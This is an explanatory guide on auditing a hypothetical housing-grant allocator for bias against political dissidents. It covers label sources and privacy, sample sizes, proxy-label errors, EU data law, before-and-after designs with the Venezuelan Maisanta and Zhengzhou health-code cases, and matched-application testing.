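People can also change their political behaviour in response to a refusal. In the town, the allocator refuses 400 dissident households in District N. Suppose they all stop criticising the town hall before an auditor classifies households by their current behaviour. The auditor would count only 1,600 dissident households, of which 1,400 got a grant, an approval rate of 87.5 percent. The rate for everyone else would be 77.8 percent, so the allocator would appear to favour dissidents. The auditor should therefore classify people by what they said or did before the decision.

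Dissent is a choice, but that doesn't make penalising it more acceptable. US credit law also protects religion and marital status, which people can change.

Mapping works less well if dissidents don't live near each other. An allocator might ignore addresses and instead lower the approval rate by 20 points for anyone with a record of complaints. In the earlier example, 30 percent of dissident households and 5 percent of others had complained, so dissidents would be 5 points less likely to get a grant. But if dissidents and complainers were spread evenly across the town, every district would have the same approval rate, and an auditor who looked only at a map would find nothing wrong.

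Finally, a sole allocator has no competitors to compare it with. Investigators could compare City National with other lenders in Los Angeles, whose loans showed that people in the neglected neighbourhoods wanted mortgages. If one office provides all the repair grants in a country, the auditor could compare regions or look at earlier schemes instead. But regional offices that follow the same instructions may share the same bias. The FHA's insurance rules applied nationwide, so comparing its offices might not have revealed the exclusion.

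## Measuring disparities when no one's politics is recorded

To compare approval rates, an auditor needs a *label* for each household in the sample, recording whether it is dissident. The hypothetical town has no such record, and making one is risky. In Venezuela, a published list of petition signers was used to punish them, and the allocator's owners could use an audit's list the same way if they obtained it. The auditor should look for the method that reveals the least about individuals while still allowing the comparison, though sometimes no such method exists.

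### Sources of labels

| Source | What it reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by area | The share of opposition voters in each area | Everyone, since the totals are already public |
| Public protest records | Names of signatories, speakers and organisers | The auditor, and anyone who obtains the auditor's copy |
| Volunteers who donate their decisions | Each volunteer's politics and grant decision | Whoever collects the donations |
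| Anonymous survey | Politics and decisions without names | The survey team, which may still recognise some households |
| Randomised response | Answers that chance has made partly false | The survey team, which can't tell which answers are true |
| Encrypted computation | Totals for each group | The auditor, as long as the parties holding the data don't collude |

Votes by area are the safest source, but they describe voters, not the applicants an auditor needs to know about. Van Bekkum (2024) raises the same problem in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, with an example modelled on a real Dutch audit of student grants. In that example, public statistics on ethnicity by postal code cover everyone who lives there, so they would probably not represent the students who received grants.

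People who sign a published petition have already made their opposition public, but matching their names to grant files creates a new list of critics with their addresses and incomes. An auditor should not add to that list by running face recognition on protest photographs. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the European Union's AI Act, the act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for law enforcement.

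Volunteers at least choose to take part, but people with a grievance are more likely to come forward. Suppose that 40 percent of refused dissident households in the town share their decisions with the auditor, and 20 percent of all other households do. The auditor would receive 280 approvals and 240 refusals from dissidents, an approval rate of 54 percent, and would report a gap of about 24 points when the true gap is 8.2.

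Anonymous surveys have the same problem, and the auditor can't check the answers against the office's files. The surveys may not be truly anonymous either, since district, type of roof damage and month of refusal can together identify a household.

In *randomised response*, each person privately rolls a die before answering whether anyone in the household has publicly criticised the town hall. Those who roll a 1 say yes, those who roll a 6 say no, and the rest tell the truth. If all 100,000 households took part, about 18,000 would say yes, and only 9 percent of those would be dissident. A leaked yes would therefore be no stronger evidence against a household than an address in District N.

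Encrypted computation can hide the answers completely. For example, two organisations could run the audit. Each household's phone splits its label (1 for dissident, 0 for other) into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each organisation. A dissident household might send 61,204 and 38,797, which add to 100,001. Dropping the 100,000 leaves the label, 1, but neither number alone reveals anything. Each organisation totals its numbers for all approved households. Adding the two totals, and again dropping every full 100,000, gives the number of approved dissidents.

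If the two organisations pool their data, or a court orders both to hand it over, the protection is lost. An auditor can also expose a household by requesting two totals that differ only by that household. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a scheme that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. But the party measuring the bias can still see each person's estimated race probabilities, so a version for dissidents would have to hide the equivalent estimates.

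### How many dissidents an audit needs

Suppose the auditor has true labels for a random sample of applicants. By convention, an audit should have at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and an 80 percent chance (its *power*) of detecting a real gap of the expected size. For the town's gap, the number of dissidents needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + (0.782 × 0.218) / 49] / 0.082²

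The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in each group's approvals. The other households add little variation because there are 49 of them for every dissident household. Without rounding the inputs, the answer is 252 dissident households. Since only 2 percent of applicants are dissident, a random sample would need about 12,600 households to include that many.

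Detecting a gap half as large would require more than 900 dissidents and about 46,000 households, nearly half of the town's applicants. Sampling only in District N, where one household in ten is dissident, would require a smaller sample, but it would miss the gap, which arises between districts.

### What errors in the labels do

Suppose the auditor has to predict which households are dissident, perhaps from petitions and letters to newspapers, and the predictions correctly flag 70 percent of dissident households and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others.

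| | Dissident | Other | Share dissident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 1,960 | 41.7% |
| Not flagged | 600 | 96,040 | 0.6% |

If the errors are unrelated to how the allocator treats people, the measured gap shrinks to

8.2 × (0.417 − 0.006) = 3.4 points

The labels are correct for 97.4 percent of households, but labeling no one a dissident would be correct for 98 percent. False alarms matter most because dissidents are such a small group. Halving the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the measured gap to 4.8 points, whereas identifying 90 percent of dissidents instead of 70 percent would raise it to only 3.9.

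An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by 0.41, but the result is sensitive to mistakes in those rates. If the auditor assumed that the prediction wrongly flagged 2 percent of other households and the true figure was 1 percent, the corrected gap would be 11.6 points. The auditor also needs a much larger sample to detect the smaller gap. Randomised response also shrinks the measured gap, because the die produces a label that correctly flags 83 percent of dissidents and wrongly flags 17 percent of others.

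| Label | Measured gap | Households needed |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 8.2 points | 12,600 |
| Predicted label | 3.4 points | 40,500 |
| Randomised response | 0.7 points | 177,000 |

The town has only 100,000 applicants, so this version of randomised response would not work there. Using the die to force fewer answers would make the gap easier to detect, but a "yes" would then be stronger evidence against the household that gave it.

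### When errors follow location

Errors in estimating who belongs to a group are often related to how people are treated. American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their area. They used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics said the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

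*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains how inferring people's race from where they live can exaggerate a disparity. In one example, an advantaged race makes up 70 of the 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in a poor one. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood would find a gap of 100 points, because the mislabelled people in each neighbourhood got the same decision as the group the auditor put them in.

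The researchers then tested the method on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants' race was known. They predicted each applicant's race from the make-up of their census tract, and labelled an applicant only if the probability of one race exceeded a threshold. This *thresholded* estimate overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The error tended to grow as the threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent. With the threshold at 90 percent, 63 percent of the applications had no label.

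Chen and colleagues also proposed a *weighted* estimate, in which a person with a 30 percent probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.3 of a member. On the mortgage data it understated the gaps. The estimate is accurate only if, among people with the same predicted probability, the outcome doesn't depend on their actual group. If lenders also treat minority applicants worse than their white neighbours, it misses that part of the gap.

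The thresholded estimate does not work in the town. Dissidents make up 10 percent of District N and 1.1 percent of the rest, so a 50 percent threshold would label nobody a dissident. If the auditor labelled everyone in District N a dissident, the measured gap would be 20 points. The weighted estimate is exactly right, at 8.2 points, because dissidents fare the same as their neighbours. But it would also be 8.2 points if the allocator refused every dissident and approved enough of their neighbours to keep the district totals unchanged.

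### What district totals leave open

An auditor may have decisions in one dataset and information about groups in another, with no way to link individuals across the two. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that such data usually can't determine the gap between groups. They showed how to calculate the smallest range that contains every gap consistent with the data.

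In the town, the allocator refuses 4,000 applications in District N, which has 1,000 dissident households, and 18,000 elsewhere, where the other 1,000 live. In both areas, the refusals could include all of the dissidents or none of them. The district totals are therefore consistent with any approval rate for dissidents from 0 to 100 percent. The gap could be as large as 79.6 points against dissidents or 22.4 points in their favour.

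Totals are more informative where nearly everyone belongs to the same group. If an estate has 100 households, 90 of them dissident, and the allocator approves 40 applications, at most 10 approvals can have gone to non-dissidents. At least 30 therefore went to dissidents, whose approval rate must lie between 33 and 44 percent. An auditor could look for such places, though few towns have any.

Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage records, predicting race from an applicant's county, income or both. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide, and all of them included zero. Using income as well as county barely helped. The method worked better on a program that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic data predicted both race and the right dose well, and the ranges showed clearly that the program was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients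 who needed one than to others who did.

The auditor can narrow the ranges by making assumptions, for example that approval rates don't change abruptly between people with similar incomes. The auditor should state these assumptions next to the result, because it may not be possible to confirm them from the data.

### Newer methods

Recent work confirms that predicted labels can distort a gap in either direction. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, combined the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of each voter's age and sex in the same postal code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When the researchers instead predicted race from names and addresses, the gap grew to $3.42, because the prediction errors were related to local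 conditions that also affect premiums. If the errors had only mixed the groups, as in the calculation for the town, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with predicted race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

Replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no labels discards information. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) reports that, in a test on American census data, this switch removed more than half of the measured disparity for one comparison among racial groups and about a tenth for another.

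A small set of true labels can also help. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses one to check whether the true gap lies between two estimates, the weighted estimate and one from a straight line fitted to people's outcomes against their predicted probability of belonging to the group. In the town, the gap would lie between them if dissidents did worse than other households with the same predicted probability, and if, among households with the same politics, those with a higher predicted probability did worse. On voting data, this method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did.

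The method would work less well for a rare group whose members are hard to predict. Suppose the auditor could predict dissent only from a person's district, and approval fell by 20 points as the share of dissidents rose from 1.1 to 10 percent. Extending that trend would give a gap of 225 points between a district with no dissidents and one with only dissidents, which is impossible because the gap can't exceed 100. As an upper limit, this would be less useful than the 79.6 points the auditor already had from counting.

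*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces BIRDiE, a method that uses surnames to reduce the bias in BISG-based estimates. In North Carolina, the most popular of these estimates put the gap in Democratic registration between white and Black voters at 24.1 points, when the actual gap was 54.6. According to Xin and colleagues, BIRDiE assumes that a surname has no link to the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. It is hard to think of a signal of dissent that would meet the same assumption. A petition signature or a complaint indicates dissent, but it could also be what leads the allocator to treat someone worse.

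Predicted labels are also risky to use when correcting a disparity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal outcomes for predicted groups don't guarantee equal outcomes for the actual groups. The town's allocator could close the measured 3.4-point gap without helping any dissidents, by approving about 110 more of the households that the auditor wrongly flagged.

### European law on political data

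Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing certain sensitive kinds of personal data, including political opinions. Auditors should assume that the prohibition covers predicted opinions as well as recorded ones.

One exception is explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. Someone who depends on an office for housing may not feel free to refuse its request. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which might include signatures on a published petition. A third allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it.

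Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 used this third exception only for *providers*, the organisations that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, of systems that the act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, and providers of AI systems that aren't classed as high-risk. A town hall that buys its software from a company can now rely on the exception too, though the extension doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

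Under the current text, the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art measures protect security and privacy, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
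- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The main difficulty for an audit of political discrimination is that the article lets providers and deployers, who control the allocator, collect data on their own critics' politics, while its ban on access by other parties may keep out an independent auditor. Van Bekkum, writing about the same conditions in the old paragraph, suggests that a provider could still receive anonymised data from a body that had collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office. That would be better for dissidents, since the office could hold the labels and give the town only totals.

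The article may also not apply. Van Bekkum explains that the act's definition of AI seems to exclude traditional rule-based software in principle, so it might not cover an allocator that just adds up points. Political opinion is not one of the six characteristics that the EU's anti-discrimination directives protect, so an auditor would probably have to rely on the article's reference to harm to fundamental rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, those rights include freedom from discrimination based on political opinion.

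The extension was contested. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text does require strict necessity, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. A town hall can use the article to find bias against dissidents in its own software, but it can also use it as a pretext for making a list of them.

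### Who should hold the labels

Collecting labels isn't safe just because it is legal. The labels should be held by a body that the allocator's owners don't appoint or fund and can't search. A statistics office may meet this test in some countries but not others. Dividing the data is safer still, with one body holding names, another labels and a third decisions, linked only by random codes. The auditor should decide in advance which totals the owners will receive, leaving out very small groups and any overlapping totals that would expose a single household.

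Before collecting any data, the auditor should commit to deleting the labels as soon as a second team has repeated the calculations. Article 4a allows an organisation to keep the data until it has corrected the bias, but in a dispute with a hostile town hall that could take years. Nobody can rerun the audit once the labels are deleted, so the report has to contain enough detail for readers to judge it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends publishing a baseline, so that readers can distinguish the effect of missing labels from the ordinary variation between audits. It also recommends publishing the results for each group, because an average can make a model look fairer when it has only become worse for everyone.

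An audit should not collect labels at all in these cases:

- The allocator's owners could seize them, or force the holder to hand them over.
- The auditor can answer the question without them, for example by rerunning the allocator without a suspect term.
- There are too few dissidents to give an answer. With 50 dissident households, the margin of error would be about 13 points, larger than the town's whole gap.
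- People can't refuse to take part without fearing for their grant.

These rules apply equally to predicted labels. In the town, 1,960 of the 3,360 flagged households are not dissident, but officials who obtained the list might punish them anyway.

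## Testing whether treatment changes after a person dissents

Dissidents may have differed from other people before they dissented, so comparing the two groups at one moment can't show that dissent changed how they were treated. An auditor who knows when a household first criticised the town hall in public can make a better comparison, between the household's treatment before and after that date. This requires holding a dated list of critics, which is at least as dangerous as holding an undated one.

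### The before-and-after design

The auditor measures how often the allocator approved protesters' applications before and after a visible act of dissent, such as a march or a signed letter. The auditor then does the same for similar people who did not act, using the same dates, and subtracts their change:

estimate = (protesters after − protesters before) − (others after − others before)

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the approval rate falls from 78 to 66 percent among protesters and from 78 to 75 percent among the others. Judging by the others, the protesters' rate would have fallen to 75 percent anyway, so the estimated effect of protesting is 66 − 75, or −9 percentage points.

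The design removes any difference in need that stays constant over time. If protesters' sounder roofs have always made them 5 percentage points less likely to get a grant, that gap appears both before and after the protest and cancels out. The same is true of a long-term illness or a low income, as long as neither the condition nor its effect on approval changes. The auditor doesn't have to measure these differences, or even know about them.

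However, constant penalties also cancel out. A household in District N faces the same 20-point penalty before and after it joins a march, so this design would show no effect. The design detects only a response to joining, so a result of zero doesn't rule out that the allocator penalises features people had all along.

The main assumption is *parallel trends*, which means that without the protest, protesters' approval rate would have changed by the same number of points as the others' rate. Nobody can observe whether this is true. It can fail even under equal treatment if the groups start at different levels. If a budget cut halves both groups' approval rates, from 80 to 40 percent among protesters and from 60 to 30 percent among others, the estimated effect of protesting is −10 points. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists a further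 assumption, *no anticipation*, that the protest has no effect before it happens. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, also assumes that one person's protest doesn't affect another person's result.

### Venezuela's Maisanta list

Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. The third petition led to a vote in August 2004, which Chávez won. Software called Maisanta then circulated widely in the public sector. Users could enter a voter's identity number to see whether that person had signed the third petition and whether they took part in several government social programmes.

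*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) used the same database to measure what happened to the signers. The national household survey recorded people's jobs and pay but not their names, so the researchers matched it to the database by parish, date of birth and sex. A parish averaged about 25,000 inhabitants, so few people shared all three. Where several voters did, the researchers kept them only if their signing records were identical. This left about 146,000 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. The researchers gave more weight to people from parishes where fewer matches succeeded.

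The gaps in employment and pay between signers and non-signers were roughly constant until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the version published two years later, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) report the same fall in earnings but a fall of 1.3 points in employment. The earnings result is firmer, since the fall in employment in the working paper is only about twice its standard error.

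The researchers also considered whether a slump in demand for educated workers could have produced the same pattern, since signers had more schooling on average. But among people who had signed nothing, those with more schooling, or in occupations and industries with many signers, showed no clear fall in earnings. The loss was concentrated among signers of the third petition, who earned about 9 percent less. People who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. They had opposed Chávez too, and their names had been online for a time, but the software didn't mark them as signers. This suggests that being on the circulated list mattered more than opposing Chávez.

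Households were supposed to complete six survey interviews, but 90 percent dropped out before the end, so Hsieh and colleagues compared signers with non-signers within each round instead of following individuals over time. If signers who lost their jobs left the country, the survey would have missed them and the estimates would be too small.

The Maisanta list was explicitly political, so the study shows how to measure a penalty for dissent but not how to find a hidden proxy. It also concerns jobs rather than benefits, though witnesses told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that officials had excluded signers from some social programmes.

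### When the allocator learns of the act

The relevant date is when the allocator could have learned of the dissent, which may be later than the act itself. The Inter-American Court's 2018 judgment in *San Miguel Sosa and others v. Venezuela* concerned three women who worked on contract for the National Border Council, a government agency. They signed the third petition in late 2003. On 31 December the agency gave each of them a new contract for the whole of 2004. In February a pro-government legislator put the signers' names online, and the agency's president ended the women's contracts in letters dated 12 March.

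The agency's executive secretary later said that the agency was reducing its staff and that the three women's signatures were a coincidence. But the agency had renewed their contracts after they signed, while their signatures were still private, and ended the contracts weeks after their names became public. San Miguel had also recorded a telephone call in which the same official appeared to confirm that the signatures were the reason. The contracts let either side withdraw with a month's notice. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the court called this clause a "veil of legality" that hid retaliation.

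An auditor should record the date each household dissented and the date the allocator could first have known about it. If treatment changes only after the second date, the allocator's knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation than a change in the household.

### The red health codes in Zhengzhou

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Chinese phone app controlled who could enter public places and use public transport. A green code allowed both. A red code was meant for people who were infected or had been exposed, and it could lead to quarantine.

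In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Hundreds of customers protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in May, and others planned to protest there on Monday 13 June. Just before the June protest, many depositors' health codes turned red. In *China's bank run victims planned to protest*, Gan describes a technology worker from Beijing who arrived on Sunday 12 June, the day after he tested negative. His health code was green when he travelled, and turned red when he scanned a local code to leave the station.

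An infection or a risky contact on the journey could explain why one traveller's code turned red, but is much less likely to explain why relatives on the same journey kept their green codes. Two depositors, each travelling with their own family on separate trips, told Sixth Tone in *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) that only their own codes had turned red. Another depositor, a teacher who had stayed at home in Jiangsu province, scanned a photograph of a Zhengzhou code and his health code turned red, but when he scanned it with his wife's phone, the result was green. He hadn't been to Henan, so his location couldn't explain the difference either.

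These comparisons resemble the before-and-after design on a very small scale. The depositor's earlier green code is the "before", and the relative shows what would probably have happened to a similar person with no money in the banks. The evidence was strong because the change was sudden, came just before a planned protest and affected only one of two people with nearly the same exposure. A district health department said that red codes had gone only to people who failed to report their arrival three days ahead, but two depositors said they had reported on time.

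One depositor said in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* that the codes of four family members in her household registration had also turned red. If officials punished some relatives too, comparing a protester with those relatives would show no difference in treatment. An auditor should therefore also compare the protester with people who have no tie to her.

The city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 bank customers for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, 446 had arrived in Henan and 871 were elsewhere. Two senior officials in the city's epidemic control centre had made the decision and asked three other people to carry it out, including officials responsible for "social stability". The authorities dismissed one of the senior officials from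 his posts and demoted the other, and the other three people received formal demerits. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors said in July that their codes had turned red again.

Unlike Maisanta, this case involved a proxy. Officials used an account at one of the banks as a sign that someone might protest. According to South China Morning Post's *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*, some people whose codes turned red hadn't planned to. Because officials used the proxy by hand, the case doesn't show that an algorithm would find one by itself.

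### How many protesters the design needs

An effect as large as a switch from green to red is visible in a few people. A fall in an approval rate needs many more. In the example with the 9-point estimate, suppose there are 200 protesters and 200 others. Treating the four approval rates as independent, the standard error is

√[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 200] = 0.061

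or 6.1 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −21 to +3 points, so the result is inconclusive. The allocator may have penalised protesters heavily or not at all. With 800 people in each group, the standard error is about 3.1 points and the interval runs from −15 to −3, which is good evidence that protesters' approval fell more than the others' did.

The rates are independent if different households apply each time. If the same households apply before and after, the auditor should calculate each household's own change. This usually gives a smaller standard error, because a household's results tend to be similar from one application to the next.

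Finding 800 protesters would be difficult in a town with 2,000 dissident households, but adding people who did not protest to the comparison group is much easier. With 200 protesters and 20,000 others, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points, just small enough for the interval to exclude zero. Adding more people to the comparison group would barely help, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the protesters.

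A comparison of 800 people can have a small standard error and still be biased if the parallel trends assumption is false. Such bias has three likely causes.

### People protest because service has already worsened

A household may protest because the office has begun to treat it badly. If the auditor concludes that the protest caused the bad treatment, the error is called *reverse causation*. In this example, the protest takes place between the second and third quarters of the year.

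| Approval rate | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters, if the allocator penalises protest | 78% | 78% | 66% | 66% |
| Protesters, if service was already worsening | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| Others | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% |

An auditor who compared only the first and last quarters would get −9 points in both cases, but the quarters in between differ. If the allocator penalises protest, the gap between protesters and others opens mainly after the protest. If service was already worsening, the gap grows steadily from the start. The auditor should therefore plot the gap for as many earlier periods as the records allow. Hsieh and colleagues did this for the years from 1997 and found a flat gap, which suggested that worsening pay or job prospects had not led people to sign.

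Reverse causation can also hide a penalty. Labour economists noticed that people's earnings often fall just before they join a training programme, which is called *Ashenfelter's dip*. Zhang explains that if the fall is temporary, earnings would recover without any training, so the programme looks better than it is. Suppose that the allocator approved only 50 percent of future protesters in the year before a protest, because many of them protested in response to an unlucky rejection. Without a penalty, their approval rate would return to about 75 percent, like everyone else's. If the allocator penalises them and approves only 66 percent, their rate still rises by 16 points while the others' rate falls by 3. Subtracting the others' change from the protesters' gives an estimate of +19 points, which wrongly suggests a large reward when the allocator imposed a 9-point penalty.

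The problem also arises when outcomes have only two values, such as approval and refusal. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) considers an extreme case, which here would mean that every refused household protests and no approved household does. Parallel trends then holds only if no household's result would ever change without a protest.

One remedy is to compare protesters and non-protesters who were all refused last year. Zhang warns that this can still fail if protest also depends on a lasting, unrecorded trait, such as readiness to argue with officials. His method also matches people on a long history of earlier results, which most housing offices may lack.

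Another remedy is to study a service that the protest wasn't about. *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (Shahn, 2022) suggests as a rule of thumb that the design works better for an action's unintended consequences than for the outcome that prompted it. If tenants march about roof repairs, the auditor could measure how long the same office takes to process their heating allowance. Few people would have joined the march because of a slow heating payment, so a delay that begins afterwards is harder to explain by reverse causation. For the same reason, a letter about the mayor's school policy is a better event to study than a complaint about a refused grant.

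### Protest changes what a person needs

An organiser may lose her job because her employer dislikes the publicity. If the grant depends on income, her chance of approval should then rise. Suppose a quarter of the 200 protesters lose their jobs, and under the published rules this raises their chance of a grant by 20 percentage points. Fair treatment would then have raised the group's approval rate by 5 points, from 75 to 80 percent. The actual rate is 66 percent, so the penalty is 14 points instead of 9.

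The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the town pays only part of the cost of a repair, someone who has lost a job may withdraw the application because they can't pay the rest. Approvals would then fall even though the allocator had ignored the protest.

To check for this, the auditor should record income and roof condition on both dates, calculate what the published rules entitled each household to, and report the change in approvals alongside the change in entitlement. It also helps to repeat the test among people whose income was unlikely to change, such as protesters who were already retired. The auditor must choose this group by its situation before the protest, because choosing protesters who kept their jobs afterward would leave out some of those whom the protest harmed most.

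Adjusting for a lost job makes sense only if the allocator's owners did not cause the loss. In Venezuela the government was also a large employer, and petition signers became less likely to work in the public sector. An auditor who adjusted for those job losses as ordinary changes in circumstances would leave part of the punishment out of the estimate.

### The allocator acts before the protest

The people who run an allocation system may act before a protest they expect. In Zhengzhou, some depositors' health codes turned red on the Saturday, two days before a planned demonstration. An auditor who compared Sunday's codes with Tuesday's would have found that some depositors' treatment had improved, because officials turned codes green again after press reports.

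In the town, suppose the housing office hears that a march is being planned and cuts the organisers' approval rate from 78 to 72 percent. After the march, the rate falls to 66 percent. If the auditor measures "before" in the weeks just ahead of the march, when other applicants' approval rate is still 78 percent, the organisers' rate falls by 6 points and the other applicants' rate by 3, so the estimate is −3 points. This misses two-thirds of the 9-point penalty, because the baseline already includes the early 6-point cut. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) gives the general result that, under certain assumptions, the usual estimate equals the true effect minus the effect of anticipation.

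The auditor should therefore start the baseline before the allocator could have known of the plan, for example before the organisers asked for a permit or printed the first leaflet. In Venezuela, some retaliation came before the Maisanta software circulated widely. The Border Council dismissed the three women months earlier, and in one set of estimates by Hsieh and colleagues, third-petition signers earned about 3 percent less in 2003 and 2004 than their earlier position would suggest. The fall in earnings after 2004 may therefore understate the total penalty.

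An earlier baseline doesn't by itself show why a gap opened. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that a gap that opens before an event may reflect anticipation, a failure of parallel trends or both. An early fall in approvals could mean that officials were punishing a planned march or that people planned it because approvals were falling. Office records may show which came first. Early punishment is more likely if approvals were steady until the permit request and staff opened the organisers' files or changed a setting soon after it.

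### Placebo events

A *placebo event* is one that should have no effect on how the allocator treats people. The auditor repeats the calculation with people who attended a concert on the day of the march in place of the marchers. Like the marchers, concertgoers may be younger than average, live near the centre and be free on a Saturday. If their approval rate also falls by 9 points relative to other people's, the cause is probably something the two crowds share, and the auditor should not attribute the drop in the marchers' rate to politics.

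The placebo event has to resemble the protest in everything except dissent. A benefit concert for the tenants' campaign would be a poor choice because attending it could also be dissent, and so would an opera if most of the marchers were students, because it would probably draw a different crowd. Attendance also has to be unconnected with earlier refusals. People don't buy concert tickets because the housing office turned them down, so a placebo concert can't rule out reverse causation. The auditor can test for that by pretending the march took place a year earlier and using only data from before the real march. An effect at the false date would mean the groups were already diverging.

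One placebo test isn't enough, because its result is as uncertain as the main one. With 200 concertgoers and 200 others, the standard error would again be about 6 points, so a fall of 5 points among concertgoers could easily be chance. If the town's records allow it, the auditor can run the test on 19 ordinary events with crowds of similar size and rank the march's result among theirs. If the march were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest fall. The auditor should choose the events before seeing any results, since an auditor who had seen them could easily drop an event, such as a football match, whose crowd did worse than the marchers.

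## Testing with matched applications

An auditor can test an allocator by submitting *matched applications*, even without access to the model or a list of dissidents. These applications are identical except for one feature suspected of being a proxy, such as an address in District N. If one version gets worse results more often than chance would explain, the feature is the reason. Because the auditor invents the applicants, the test puts no real critic at risk and works even though dissidents are rare.

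### Paired testers in housing

The method comes from investigations of housing discrimination. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces it to partnerships between scholars and community groups in the 1950s. Two testers of different races separately visit the same agent and ask about the same advertised home. The organisers give them similar incomes and households to describe, usually decide at random who goes first, and have each tester independently record what the agent said and offered.

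The largest American study of housing discrimination using matched testers, in 2012, used 8,047 pairs. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports that agents rarely refused to meet minority testers, but told Black homebuyers of roughly 17 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white homebuyers.

Two testers are never identical, and Oh and Yinger acknowledge that an unmatched trait could affect the results. Many researchers now send e-mails instead, using names that suggest the sender's ethnicity, because they can assign the names at random. The e-mail method suits an allocator that works from forms.

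### Building the applications

The auditor starts from the published rules and invents several hundred households with a range of incomes and roof damage. For each household, the auditor prepares two applications, one with an address in District N and one with an address elsewhere. The two houses should be the same age and in the same wind zone, so that both applicants are equally entitled under the rules. Two forms with the same name might trigger a check for duplicates, so the auditor can use different names and telephone numbers, assigned at random. The order of submission should also be random, in case the money runs low between the two applications.

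Most of the households should be close to the cut-off for a grant, because an address is unlikely to change the decision on a collapsed roof or an undamaged one.

Some allocators, especially those built on language models, can give different decisions on the same application. The auditor should therefore submit each version several times and average the results. This measures each pair more precisely but doesn't add pairs. An auditor who submitted 500 pairs five times each and counted them as 2,500 would overstate the certainty of the result.

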